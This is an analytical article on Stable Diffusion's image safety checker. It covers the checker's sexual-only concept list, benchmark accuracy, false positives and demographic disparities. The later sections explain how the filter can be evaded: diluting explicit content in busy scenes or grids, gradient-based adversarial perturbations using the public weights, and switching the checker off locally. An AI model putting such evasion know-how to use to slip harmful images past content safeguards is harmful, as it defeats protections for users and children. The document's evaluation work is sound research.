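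Keeping the encoder secret may also offer less protection than it seems to. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from one encoder's space into another's without any examples of the same text in both. For one pair of text encoders, the translated vector was closest to the correct counterpart 99% of the time. But the method has to learn from a collection of vectors from each encoder, and the checker contains only 20.

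A simpler method would work even if the text encoder were private. The checker runs on the user's own computer, so its image encoder has to be there too. Anyone could run thousands of labelled photographs through that encoder and note which ones came closest to each stored vector. If the closest photographs to one vector all showed red bicycles, the concept would be clear enough without the exact phrase.

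## Which kinds of harmful image does it ignore?

The safety checker ignores harm that isn't sexual. All 17 blocked concepts refer to nudity or sex, so the filter has no stored vector for violence, gore, hate symbols, self-harm or deceptive pictures of real people. It may still block a violent picture for some other reason, for instance because the victim is partly undressed.

### Violence, children and real people

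Rando and colleagues confirmed this by generating pictures and checking which ones the filter passed. It passed pictures of bloody killings, including killings of children, and of a starving, injured child. It also passed realistic pictures of well-known people in absurd situations, which OpenAI prohibited in DALL·E at the time. The researchers published examples rather than counts and didn't try to cover every kind of offensive content, so their tests can't establish a failure rate. The recovered list shows why such pictures pass, which makes a rate less necessary.

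The three special-care concepts only raise the 17 sexual margins by 0.01, so they are not a general safeguard for children. Suppose a violent picture of a child has a similarity of 0.15 to each blocked concept, roughly the average for an unrelated picture and text. Against the lowest threshold, 0.18, its margin is −0.03. A special-care match raises the margin to −0.02, which is still negative, so the picture passes.

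Raising the adjustment to 0.05 would make the filter block this picture, but it would also block an ordinary school portrait with the same similarity scores. To tell the two apart, the filter would need a concept that describes the violence.

Deceptive pictures of real people are harder to catch with any list of phrases. A phrase can name a politician, but whether a picture of that politician deceives anyone depends largely on who publishes it and what they say about it. A filter that checks only the picture could block every image of the politician, including satire, or allow them all.

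### A test with pictures from the public

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) tested the filter on pictures from a public competition that ran from July to October 2023. Participants typed prompts that looked harmless, and the site returned up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Participants submitted any picture they considered harmful. 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs.

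Five professional raters judged each pair. The researchers counted a picture as safe if at least three of the five called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise. They compared these labels with the safety checker's decisions:

| Human label | Filter flagged it | Filter passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 28.2% | 42.3% |
| Safe | 1.3% | 28.2% |

The raters thus judged 70.5% of the pictures unsafe. The filter caught 40% of these (a recall of 28.2/70.5), and the raters agreed with about 96% of its flags (a precision of 28.2/29.5).

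The precision would be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer pictures are unsafe. The filter wrongly flagged about 4.4% (1.3/29.5) of the safe pictures. If 10 pictures in 1,000 were unsafe and the same rates held, it would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 44 safe ones, for a precision of about 8%. The real figure is probably higher, because every safe picture in this test had seemed harmful to at least one participant, and everyday pictures should be easier to classify.

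The checker's narrow scope explains less than half of the misses behind its low recall. Quaye and colleagues warn that it focuses on sexual content and will probably miss other harms, but it also missed many sexual pictures. At least three raters marked 769 pictures as sexually explicit, 214 as violent or graphic, and 4 as hateful. The checker correctly flagged about 428 pictures of any kind (28.2% of 1,518). Even if all 428 were sexual, it still missed 341 sexual pictures, or 53% of its roughly 642 misses.

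The competition's design may have made these sexual pictures unusually hard for the filter to catch. Participants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produced harmful pictures, and the image models already had some safety filtering, which may have removed the most blatant results before participants saw them. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the filter would catch among the pictures a typical user generates.

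Quaye and colleagues also ran the pictures through seven proprietary image classifiers, each trained to detect particular harms, and counted a picture as flagged if any of the seven flagged it. Together, the classifiers had 86% recall and 94% precision. Most of the improvement over the safety checker came from sexual pictures, of which they caught 99.5%. Even with their wider scope, they caught only 59% of the unsafe pictures among the 259 that at least two raters considered violent.

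Even people disagree about some harms. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pictures, but three or more raters agreed in only 3 cases. Quaye and colleagues suggest that judgements of stereotypes depend heavily on people's backgrounds and experience. A longer list of concepts or a better classifier would not settle that disagreement.

### The filter's scope against a broader policy

OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E is broader than the checker's list, with 11 categories of unsafe image. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used those categories in *UnsafeBench*. They gathered 10,146 pictures, about half from LAION-5B and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, then judged 4,048 of them unsafe and sorted these by category.

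| Category | Examples | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | nudity, sexual acts | 683 |
| Shocking | gore, bodily fluids | 594 |
| Political | politicians, protests | 487 |
| Illegal activity | drug use, theft | 448 |
| Violence | assaults, torture | 406 |
| Spam | unsolicited advertising | 316 |
| Deception | major conspiracies | 281 |
| Health | disease, treatment | 279 |
| Harassment | threats, bullying | 209 |
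| Self-harm | suicide, cutting | 185 |
| Hate | hateful symbols | 160 |

Qu and colleagues scored each classifier only on the content it was built to detect, so they scored the safety checker only on sexual pictures. These make up 17% of the unsafe pictures, so a filter that caught all of them and nothing else would miss 83% of what this policy calls unsafe. It might miss slightly less, because the annotators gave each picture only its main category, and some pictures labeled violent may also contain nudity.

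Covering only one category out of 11 is less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI wrote the policy for its own service. The policy restricts pictures of ballot boxes and vaccinations, which few people running a model on their own computer would want a filter to black out. It also leaves out some things that might worry people. It defines "deception" as conspiracies and events in ongoing geopolitical conflicts, so it has no separate category for faked photographs of real people. The filter's more serious gaps are in violence, gore, self-harm and hate, which together account for 1,345 of the unsafe pictures, about twice as many as the sexual category.

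CLIP's embeddings contain usable information about shocking and violent pictures, so CLIP itself doesn't explain these gaps. Q16, the classifier that learned from people's moral ratings of pictures, also uses CLIP embeddings, and in Qu and colleagues' tests it had an F1 score of 0.784 on shocking pictures and 0.648 on violent ones. The checker's makers could have added phrases for gore and violence to the list.

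It is less certain how well such phrases would have worked. Q16 compares pictures with two text embeddings that its developers adjusted using labelled pictures, and an unadjusted phrase might do worse. Even Q16 scored only 0.533 on hate and 0.483 on self-harm. GPT-4V, a much larger OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures, scored 0.423 on hate and missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Adding one phrase to the checker's list would probably have caught a fair amount of gore but far fewer hate symbols.

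### Offensive words and other recent tests

Newer image models can write legible words in a picture, so an otherwise harmless scene may contain a slur on a sign. In the 2026 conference paper *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues tested whether filters catch such text. They had four models generate pictures containing insults, slurs or sexual terms, and compared the safety checker with a program that reads the words in a picture and passes them to a text classifier.

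| Image model | Safety checker flagged | Reading the text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| SD3 | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| FLUX | 46.5% | 90.8% |

The checker did better than one might expect from its list of concepts. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which learned to connect pictures with text and so recognises some written words. The list may help too, since several of the 17 concepts are also swear words or insults. A picture of one of these words in large letters could come close to that concept's vector without showing any nudity. Legibility probably matters as well, since both methods did best on FLUX and worst on SDXL. The comparison covers only offensive words, so it doesn't measure how often the checker would flag a harmless sign.

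Other recent tests mix sexual and non-sexual content. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the checker on 400 pictures generated from prompts on sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political themes. Two people labelled each picture and discussed any disagreements. The checker matched their final labels for 59.0% of the pictures, compared with 73.5% for a CLIP-based classifier trained on those five themes and 89.2% for a service called Moderation API. The checker was never meant to catch violent pictures, so its low ranking is expected, but an average over all five themes doesn't show how often it missed the sexual pictures it should have caught.

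High flagging rates don't prove wider coverage either. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the checker flagged 38% of images from prompts in a violence category and 40% from prompts in a sexual one. No one labelled these images by hand, so the flagged images from violence prompts may have contained nudity or been false positives.

### What the makers told users

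Narrow filters are common, and a nudity filter is arguably not defective for ignoring violence, provided its makers say what it is for. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested NudeNet, the nudity detector mentioned earlier, on six collections of unsafe pictures. Its accuracy was 0.438 on sexual images and zero on weapons, violence, hangings, gunmen and cigarettes. One of the weapon detectors they tested scored 0.742 on weapons and zero on sexual images. Developers can combine such tools if they know what each one covers.

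Commercial moderation services that cover many kinds of harm also handle some of them poorly. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used moderation tools from OpenAI and Amazon on pictures generated from self-harm prompts, and reports that the tools flagged up to 73% of one model's pictures as violent but labelled no more than 12.7% of any model's pictures as self-harm. It would be unreasonable to expect a free filter from 2022 to handle every category well.

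However, that reply holds only if the makers clearly stated the filter's scope, and in 2022 they didn't. Stability AI called it a "Safety Classifier", which could describe a filter for gore as well as one for nudity. The diffusers warning used the label "NSFW", which many people also apply to graphic violence. The filter's model card came only three months later. Rando and colleagues note that when someone asked the developers what the hidden concepts were, the answer did not mention the plain-text list in LAION's repository.

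The licence could have added to the confusion, since the filter mostly checked for adult sexual imagery, which the licence allowed. A developer could have wrongly assumed that the filter enforced the licence's restrictions, when it enforced almost none of them except the ban on sexual images of children.

This mattered because people were already building on the model, and its users included children. Rando and colleagues concluded that the filter was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards, and that poor documentation had kept developers from recognising the risks and adding stronger filters. A developer could have found the gap by testing a few violent pictures, but would have had to suspect that a "safety" filter might not check for violence. Even Rando and colleagues, who had studied the code closely, described the filter's purely sexual scope as surprising.

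## How accurate is it on sexual images?

The safety checker recognises sexual pictures about as well as other small classifiers of its time. But it does worse on AI-generated pictures, the only kind it checks in Stable Diffusion, than on ordinary pictures from the web.

### Scores on UnsafeBench

The most detailed comparison is *UnsafeBench*, which Qu and colleagues first posted in 2024. They used 158 search terms, covering all 11 categories in OpenAI's policy, to find 12,932 possibly unsafe pictures in LAION-5B and Lexica. Two of the researchers independently labelled each picture safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third labelled the pictures they disagreed on. The team then discarded 2,786 unusable pictures, such as blurry ones, which left 10,146.

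The annotators' agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Qu and colleagues call this moderate. The figure covers all 11 categories, and people probably agree more about nudity than about harassment. Even so, no classifier can match the labels perfectly if the annotators often disagreed.

The table gives F1 scores for sexual pictures only.

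| Classifier | How it works | Web pictures | AI-generated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Safety checker | CLIP and 17 stored phrases | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA | Open model that answers questions about pictures | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | Another open model of this type | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
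| MultiHeaded | CLIP with added layers trained on AI-generated pictures | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | CLIP with a small network trained on web pictures | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | Separate network trained on about 160,000 labelled pictures | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |

The checker came second overall, although nobody had trained it on labelled pictures. The test had 683 sexual pictures, so chance alone can move a recall of 0.8 by about 0.03 in either direction. The checker's lead over LLaVA and InstructBLIP is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between the checker and NudeNet is much too large.

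The overall ranking flatters the checker, though. Stable Diffusion's users need it to judge generated pictures, and on those it came fifth of seven.

You can't tell from an F1 score of 0.727 whether a filter is too strict or too lenient. A filter scores about 0.73 if it catches 60% of sexual images and 92% of the images it flags are sexual. It would get the same score if those two percentages were swapped.

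Qu and colleagues link the drop on AI-generated pictures to training data. LAION's detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world pictures and do worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated pictures and does better on them. This explains the safety checker's drop less well, because its makers never trained it as a filter. But CLIP was trained on internet pictures from 2021 or earlier, few of which resembled the ones Stable Diffusion makes.

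The source of the pictures may also have contributed. Most of Lexica's pictures come from Stable Diffusion, and some may have been made with the safety checker on. If so, the checker had already removed the explicit pictures it was best at catching, and the test measured it on what was left.

GPT-4V had the best overall score but was a poor substitute for a free filter on a home computer. Classifying 1,000 pictures with it took Qu and colleagues 50 minutes and cost about $20. Its results also depended on the wording of the question. Across all 11 categories, its F1 was 0.61 when they asked only whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they also defined unsafe content.

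### Missed nudes and newer classifiers

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a simpler test on 1,000 pictures, all showing nudity. The safety checker, which the paper calls "CLIP-distance", missed 13.6% of them. NudeNet missed 8.8%, though its developers may have trained it on some of the same pictures. LAION's detector missed 2.7%, and the paper's own model, HySAC, missed 0.5%.

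On a test without harmless pictures, a classifier can improve its score by flagging more images. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* reports that, at the threshold that produced the 0.5% figure, HySAC wrongly flagged 43.7% of the safe pictures in a second, mixed collection. A slightly higher threshold cut these false positives to 16.5% but raised the share of missed nudes to 10.8%, close to the safety checker's 13.6%.

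The mixed collection is a poor guide to the checker's accuracy because its unsafe pictures include violence and firearms, which the checker doesn't check for. The published figures are also inconsistent. Error rates of 2.0% on the 237 safe pictures and 22.1% on the 205 unsafe ones imply an accuracy of about 89%, but the paper reports 77.8%.

LAION's detector is a small network that takes a picture's ViT-L/14 embedding and returns a probability between 0 and 1, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *NSFW Classifier*. The safety checker receives the same 768 numbers, which makes the two useful to compare. The detector missed far fewer nudes, so the embeddings must contain information about nudity that the checker's 17 phrases and thresholds don't use. But a later test showed that the detector also blocks many more harmless pictures of women.

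Qu and colleagues also found that labelled examples improve a CLIP filter a great deal on similar pictures and much less on unfamiliar ones. They trained CLIP-based classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench and tested them on the rest. A single trained layer on top of CLIP had an F1 of 0.859 across all categories, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V on the same pictures. On five outside collections, its average F1 fell to 0.752, while GPT-4V averaged 0.830.

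Many classifiers from 2025 and 2026 use vision-language models, which take written instructions along with a picture. An operator can describe what to block in ordinary sentences and change the description without retraining the model. SafeVision, one such classifier from Xu and colleagues, correctly classified 92.0% and 91.3% of the pictures in its developers' two test collections, outperforming OpenAI's GPT-4o on both. One of the collections has separate categories for sex organs, women's breasts, adult cartoons and merely "sexy" pictures, whereas the safety checker gives a single yes or no.

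These models are usually slower. *KidsNanny* (2026) reports that LlavaGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, takes more than four seconds per picture. Xu and colleagues put SafeVision at about 0.3 seconds. Companies such as Falconsai and Freepik also offer small image classifiers for users who need only a yes or no on nudity.

The safety checker caught at most 56% of the sexual pictures in the Adversarial Nibbler competition, while the seven proprietary classifiers together caught 99.5%. This is a more direct comparison than accuracy figures from different collections, which can't show how far the newer tools are ahead of the checker.

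### Why explicit pictures get through

The checker represents a whole picture as a single vector. If an explicit figure takes up a small part of a busy scene, the vector mostly describes harmless content, and the picture's scores may stay below every threshold.

Suppose that an explicit figure alone would have a similarity of 0.25 to a blocked concept, and that its surroundings alone would have 0.15, about the average for an unrelated picture and text. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the score for the whole picture depends on how much of it the figure fills. At 20%, the score is

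0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.17,

which is below a threshold of 0.19, so the picture passes. The figure would have to fill about 40% of the picture before the checker blocked it. CLIP doesn't really weigh things by area, and a small but striking object can have a large effect on the vector. The example only shows why the same figure can be blocked in a close-up and missed in a crowd.

Shrinking the picture makes small details even harder to recognise. A figure 64 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture is only 28 pixels wide in the checker's copy, which is the width of two of the patches CLIP divides the picture into.

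Rando and colleagues called this effect "prompt dilution", because a prompt with many unrelated details tends to produce such a picture. In one of their tests, the explicit content was part of a larger street scene, and about half of the images passed the checker. They didn't report how many images they generated, so the figure is rough, and it covers only one type of scene.

Newer classifiers also have this weakness. For *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues generated 36,000 unsafe pictures with varied harmless surroundings. The classifiers they tested, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual ones. GPT-4o and Gemini can describe a scene in detail, so representing a picture by one CLIP vector can't be the only cause. The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers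 were looking for surroundings that cause mistakes.

Qu and colleagues grouped the sexual pictures in UnsafeBench that the safety checker, LAION's detector and NudeNet had misclassified. Among the generated pictures that had wrongly passed, some groups showed nudity in an artistic style, and others contained grids of four or nine small pictures.

In a three-by-three grid, each picture is about 75 pixels wide in the checker's copy, and one vector represents all nine. If only one picture is explicit, the other eight dilute its effect on that vector.

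Qu and colleagues labeled pictures by what they showed, whatever the style, but acknowledge that people may disagree about whether explicit content in a painting is unsafe. Someone who thinks a painted nude should pass would count some of the checker's misses on artistic pictures as correct decisions, and would give it a better score on AI-generated pictures.

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of style and layout by turning real-world pictures that classifiers had judged correctly into oil paintings and grids. Accuracy generally fell as the painting style grew stronger and the grids got finer. The experiment used only 17 original pictures and 153 variations, and it covered LAION's detector, NudeNet and Q16 but not the safety checker. In the version published at a security conference in 2025, they say only that these features "might disrupt" a classifier's predictions. The only evidence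 on the safety checker is the groups of misclassified pictures, which it shares with two other filters.

### Checking a picture region by region

Rando and colleagues suggested dividing a picture into parts and running the safety check on each one. An explicit figure that fills 5% of a scene might fill most of its own part, so harmless surroundings could no longer dilute it. The method would also suit grids of pictures, because the filter could enlarge each one and check it separately.

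The main cost is more false positives. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, and each of nine regions carries the same risk independently, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.086,

or almost 9%. The true increase would probably be smaller, since regions of the same picture have a lot in common. On the other hand, a region without its context can be harder to judge. A bare shoulder may look more suggestive in a close-up than in a photograph of a swimming race.

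The checker's makers would also have had to choose new thresholds, because they set the existing ones for whole pictures. The extra computing time would matter less, because each region would need one more pass through CLIP's image encoder, while generating the picture already takes about 50 passes through a larger network.

Rando and colleagues also suggested retraining CLIP to give more weight to explicit content. The check would still take a single pass, but the developers would need labelled explicit pictures, which the existing safety checker did not require.

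### How often it blocks harmless pictures

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) has the best figures on false positives. It tested the safety checker on more than 34,000 harmless pictures and compared it with LAION's detector and an older network called NSFW-CNN. The audit and the later paper on HySAC both call the checker "CLIP-distance".

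| Pictures | Number | Safety checker flagged | LAION's detector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (no people) | 11,685 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| COCO (people) | 11,628 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Conceptual Captions (people) | 11,106 | 4.7% | 7.5% |

Google collected the Conceptual Captions pictures from the web automatically and selected them less strictly than COCO's were. Leu and colleagues treated every picture as safe but note that this collection may contain more that look like adult material. Some of the flags may therefore have been reasonable. The 4.7% is close to the 4.4% of safe pictures that the checker wrongly flagged in the Adversarial Nibbler competition, even though those pictures were AI-generated.

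At these rates, the checker would block 11 to 47 of every 1,000 harmless pictures a user generates, enough to explain the frustration of users like Boykis.

Safe Latent Diffusion, a paper on steering Stable Diffusion away from inappropriate content, left the checker out of its experiments because of the checker's high false-positive rate, but gave no figure. The paper counted a picture as sexually inappropriate only if it showed exposed genitals. The checker also has concepts for breasts and nipples, so it would block some pictures that the paper treated as acceptable. The paper did consider the checker suitable for warning users and hiding possibly inappropriate pictures, which was roughly the purpose that Stability AI had announced.

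### Donald Trump in a swimming pool

Rando and colleagues found a stranger false positive. They generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked eight. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. Swimwear can't explain this result, because the other people were in the same scene, though *ASCG* (2026) notes that it often causes mistakes in nudity detectors.

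Rando and colleagues found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw". They didn't establish why. Perhaps people often labeled pictures of Trump that way as a joke or a political comment, and CLIP learned the association from their captions.

With eight of 15 pictures blocked, the true blocking rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The sample is still large enough to show a difference between subjects. Rando and colleagues didn't say how many pictures they made of each comparison subject, but if they made 15 of Biden and the checker treated the two men alike, the probability that all eight blocked pictures would be of Trump is about 1 in 900.

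The result applies to one man in one scene. The researchers noticed the problem by accident and then investigated it, so the result isn't evidence of how many other public figures have the same problem. To find out, someone would have to choose a list of names in advance and generate many pictures of each.

Single examples provide even less information, because they show that the checker makes absurd mistakes but not how often. Rando and colleagues reported that it had flagged abstract images, but a Twitter user had shared those images because the result was odd. In the fast.ai forum post *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user describes a flagged picture of a toy cat "flying a plane". Another user suggested that the words were close to those of adult content, but the checker never receives the prompt, so the words could matter only through the picture they produced.

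Leu and colleagues found a clearer pattern among their false positives. They hid random parts of each picture and recorded how the checker's result changed, to see which parts mattered most. The four themes were women's faces, sausages, donuts and people eating. In the pictures of people eating, the checker responded mainly to the food. The other two classifiers didn't flag any of the pictures that showed only food.

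The auditors guessed that some of the hidden concepts were similar in shape to these foods. They wrote that the 17 concepts were unknown, although Rando and colleagues had published them two years earlier. The published list includes several body parts, which supports the guess. It also suggests why the trained classifiers avoided the mistake. Their training could include ordinary pictures labelled safe, which would correct such errors, but the checker's stored phrases are not corrected this way.

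### Gender, skin tone and age

Leu and colleagues also compared false positives across groups of people. They used other researchers' labels for perceived gender, skin tone and age (COCO had no age labels), and included only pictures in which everyone belonged to the same group. The table shows the share of harmless pictures that the safety checker flagged.

| Perceived group | Conceptual Captions | COCO |
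|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Men | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Lighter skin | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Darker skin | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Aged 0 to 14 | 9.1% | – |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 6.8% | – |
| Aged 30 to 64 | 4.0% | – |
| Aged 65 or over | 5.8% | – |

The audit's main conclusion, that such classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men, is only partly true of the safety checker. In Conceptual Captions it flagged women about a third more often, a gap too large to be chance in a sample of this size. In COCO there was practically no difference. LAION's detector had a far larger gap in Conceptual Captions, where it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. Its low miss rate on nudes comes with these false positives, since the HySAC paper used the same settings for both classifiers.

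Skin tone made a larger difference than gender. The safety checker flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people about three times as often as pictures of darker-skinned people in Conceptual Captions, and about twice as often in COCO. Leu and colleagues urge caution because the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. This makes the figures for darker skin less precise, since they are based on 17 flagged pictures in one collection and 10 in the other, but gaps this wide are still unlikely to be due to chance.

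The cause is less certain because the audit compared whatever pictures the collections contained, and these may differ in clothing, pose and setting as well as skin tone. If one group appears more often in beach or fashion photographs, for example, a filter could flag it more often without responding to skin tone. The comparison between women and men has the same problem. A stronger test would change only the person in each scene, as Rando and colleagues tried to do with their swimming-pool pictures.

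In the audit's published figures, children had the highest rate of any group, with 68 of 745 pictures flagged. According to its text, however, the checker flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often. The rate for people over 65 is much less reliable because it comes from only 13 flagged pictures out of 223.

Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in diapers or without clothes. Leu and colleagues gave no other explanation for the high rate. The special-care concepts probably account for some of the safety checker's high rate, because they make the filter slightly stricter with pictures of children.

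## What does a public design mean for deliberate evasion?

How much the public design helps an evader depends on who runs the safety checker. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers control the filter, so they don't need to evade it. A website that runs the model can enforce the filter, but anyone can download an exact copy of the filter and study it. Hiding the wording of the concepts made almost no difference in either case.

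### On the user's own computer

The checker is on by default, but anyone running Stable Diffusion on their own computer can disable it, because the program is open source and they can change any part of it. A more accurate filter would be just as optional if it ran on the user's computer.

The default safety checker still protects people who don't want to see explicit pictures, which was the purpose Stability AI announced. It also protects people who use the model through someone else's program, such as a child using an app that a parent installed.

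Measures inside the model are harder to undo. If developers remove explicit pictures from the training data, a user can't bring them back by deleting a separate filter. But a user can train a public model further, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a trade-press article, reports that people have already adapted several image models this way to generate illegal content. It also reports that limited extra training can often reverse attempts to remove unsafe knowledge from a model.

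### On someone else's computer

A hosted service generates pictures on its own machines, so it can withhold blocked images from users, but the operator has to choose to do so. Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers, keeps a safety checker on for pictures that people make on its website with two newer models, SDXL and Flux, according to its help page *Safety checking*. Developers who connect their own software to the service can turn the checker off, because it sometimes flags harmless pictures and they may prefer another filter.

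If a service enforces the Stable Diffusion checker, its users see only whether a picture comes back black. With a downloaded copy, they can also see the similarity, threshold and margin for each of the 20 concepts, and they can test as many pictures as they like in a way the service can't detect.

Private filters reveal much less. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a hosted image generator that can report safety scores to developers, but only to one decimal place. It returns no scores for blocked pictures, though developers can still get a code for the category that caused the block, such as violence. Google never discloses the scores from some of its internal filters. Its scores are on a different scale from the checker's, but the same rounding would turn all the checker's thresholds, which range from 0.18 to 0.22, into 0.2.

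NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about a system, including its training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the results, and gray-box attackers fall in between. By this definition, the safety checker's users are gray-box attackers, because OpenAI didn't publish CLIP's training pictures. But users don't need those pictures to calculate what the filter does. For evasion, they have white-box access in the usual sense, because they have the code and weights.

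Anyone with the copy can also calculate how each score responds to changes in the picture. Every step from the pixels to the similarities is arithmetic whose result changes smoothly, or nearly so, as the pixels change. Such a calculation is called differentiable. It has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the similarity would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. Standard software can compute the gradient because developers use the same kind of calculation to train neural networks.

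The only abrupt step is the final comparison with the threshold. Its yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a picture was close to the limit, and most tiny changes to the picture leave the answer unchanged. This would make evasion harder for someone who saw only the answer, but someone with the code can read the similarity just before the comparison.

### Why tiny changes can alter the result

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misjudge it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. NIST credits two research groups with independently discovering, in 2013, an effective way to find such changes using gradients. Researchers later showed that changes to physical objects can work too. Black and white stickers on a road sign misled a sign classifier, and printed eyeglass frames fooled a face-recognition system.

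A rough calculation shows how changes that nobody can see might have a large effect. The checker's reduced copy of a picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose (the figure is invented) that a barely visible change to one of these numbers moves a similarity by one millionth. If the changes are random, some raise the similarity and others lower it, and they mostly cancel out. Their typical total is

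√150,528 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0004,

which hardly ever matters. If every change pushes in the same direction, the total is

150,528 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.15.

That is about the difference between the similarity of an unrelated picture and text (0.15) and that of a picture and its own caption (0.30). Real networks don't simply add up the effects of their pixels, but the example shows why a filter can withstand random noise but not a change of the same size that follows the gradient.

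Almost any neural network has this weakness, but fixed thresholds on a public encoder make it worse. Every copy of the same version produces the same result for the same file, so an outsider can test a picture at home and know whether a service running that version will flag it. With a private filter, the outsider would have to build a substitute model and hope the results carried over. NIST lists this as a known method of attack, but it takes more work than testing an exact copy.

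All 17 concept tests use the same embedding from the same encoder, so an image alteration that distorts the embedding affects all of them. This limits how much protection the number of concepts adds. A second filter with a different encoder would be a more independent check.

### Why hiding the words didn't help

Someone trying to evade the checker needs the stored concept vectors, which shipped with the model, but not the words they came from. The checker tests for a concept by comparing the picture's embedding with that concept's 768 stored numbers. The calculation and its gradient are the same whether the person knows the concept as "nude" or as "concept 7".

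Hiding the words made the filter harder to understand until Rando and colleagues recovered them. But a white-box attacker could already evade the filter without knowing the words, so publishing the list gave such an attacker little extra help.

The words may have saved people with less technical skill some effort. The list shows, for example, that the filter has no concept for violence, but a few test pictures would show the same. Rando and colleagues point out that diluting an explicit picture with harmless details doesn't require the words either.

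To protect the filter from white-box analysis, the makers would have had to hide the vectors or the encoder, which they couldn't do in a filter that runs on the user's computer. Encrypting the vectors would only have delayed the analysis, since the program must decrypt them before it can compare them with a picture. A hosted service can keep its vectors secret, but only if they differ from the ones released with Stable Diffusion.

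### How the checker did in a robustness test

Qu and colleagues measured this weakness in UnsafeBench. For each of seven classifiers, they drew three random samples of 500 pictures that the classifier had judged correctly. They then changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between no colour and full colour. They call the share of altered pictures that the classifier still judged correctly its robust accuracy.

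The four methods were random noise and three that calculate their changes from the classifier's gradients. The table gives the average result over all four and the lowest result for any one method on either kind of picture.

| Classifier | Average, web pictures | Average, AI-generated | Lowest single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.725 | 0.666 | 0.458 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.563 | 0.634 | 0.163 |
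| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.507 | 0.444 | 0.000 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.507 | 0.408 | 0.001 |
| Q16 | 0.417 | 0.357 | 0.001 |
| Safety checker | 0.413 | 0.355 | 0.000 |
| NudeNet | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.000 |

The averages overstate the checker's robustness because they include random noise, which almost never changed its decisions. Its robust accuracy under noise was 1.000 on web pictures and 0.999 on AI-generated ones, and these scores make up a quarter of each average. Without them, the checker averages about 0.22 on web pictures and 0.14 on AI-generated ones, while LLaVA still averages 0.65 and 0.57.

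Even those figures overstate the checker's robustness, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The strongest method changed the checker's decision on every picture in every sample. It was almost as effective against all the other small classifiers, including those trained on labelled pictures, so the checker's 17 phrases and hand-set thresholds can't be the main cause of its fragility. Any of these classifiers would be fragile if an attacker had its weights.

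For six of the seven classifiers, it was easier to alter an AI-generated picture so that it was misclassified than to do the same with a web picture. Qu and colleagues found that four small classifiers tended to give lower confidence scores to AI-generated pictures. Lower confidence puts a picture closer to the line between safe and unsafe, so a smaller change can push it across.

The test used pictures that each classifier had judged correctly, which can include harmless pictures that the alteration caused it to block. The result therefore doesn't measure the share of explicit pictures that would get through. The comparison with LLaVA and InstructBLIP is also slightly uneven. An attack on a small classifier only has to cause a wrong answer, while an attack on these two had to produce a particular written reply, which may have been harder within the same limit of 100 rounds.

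Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of their white-box test because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's gradients. Keeping the weights private prevented these researchers from running the test, but it doesn't show that GPT-4V would have passed.

### Someone who supplies only a prompt

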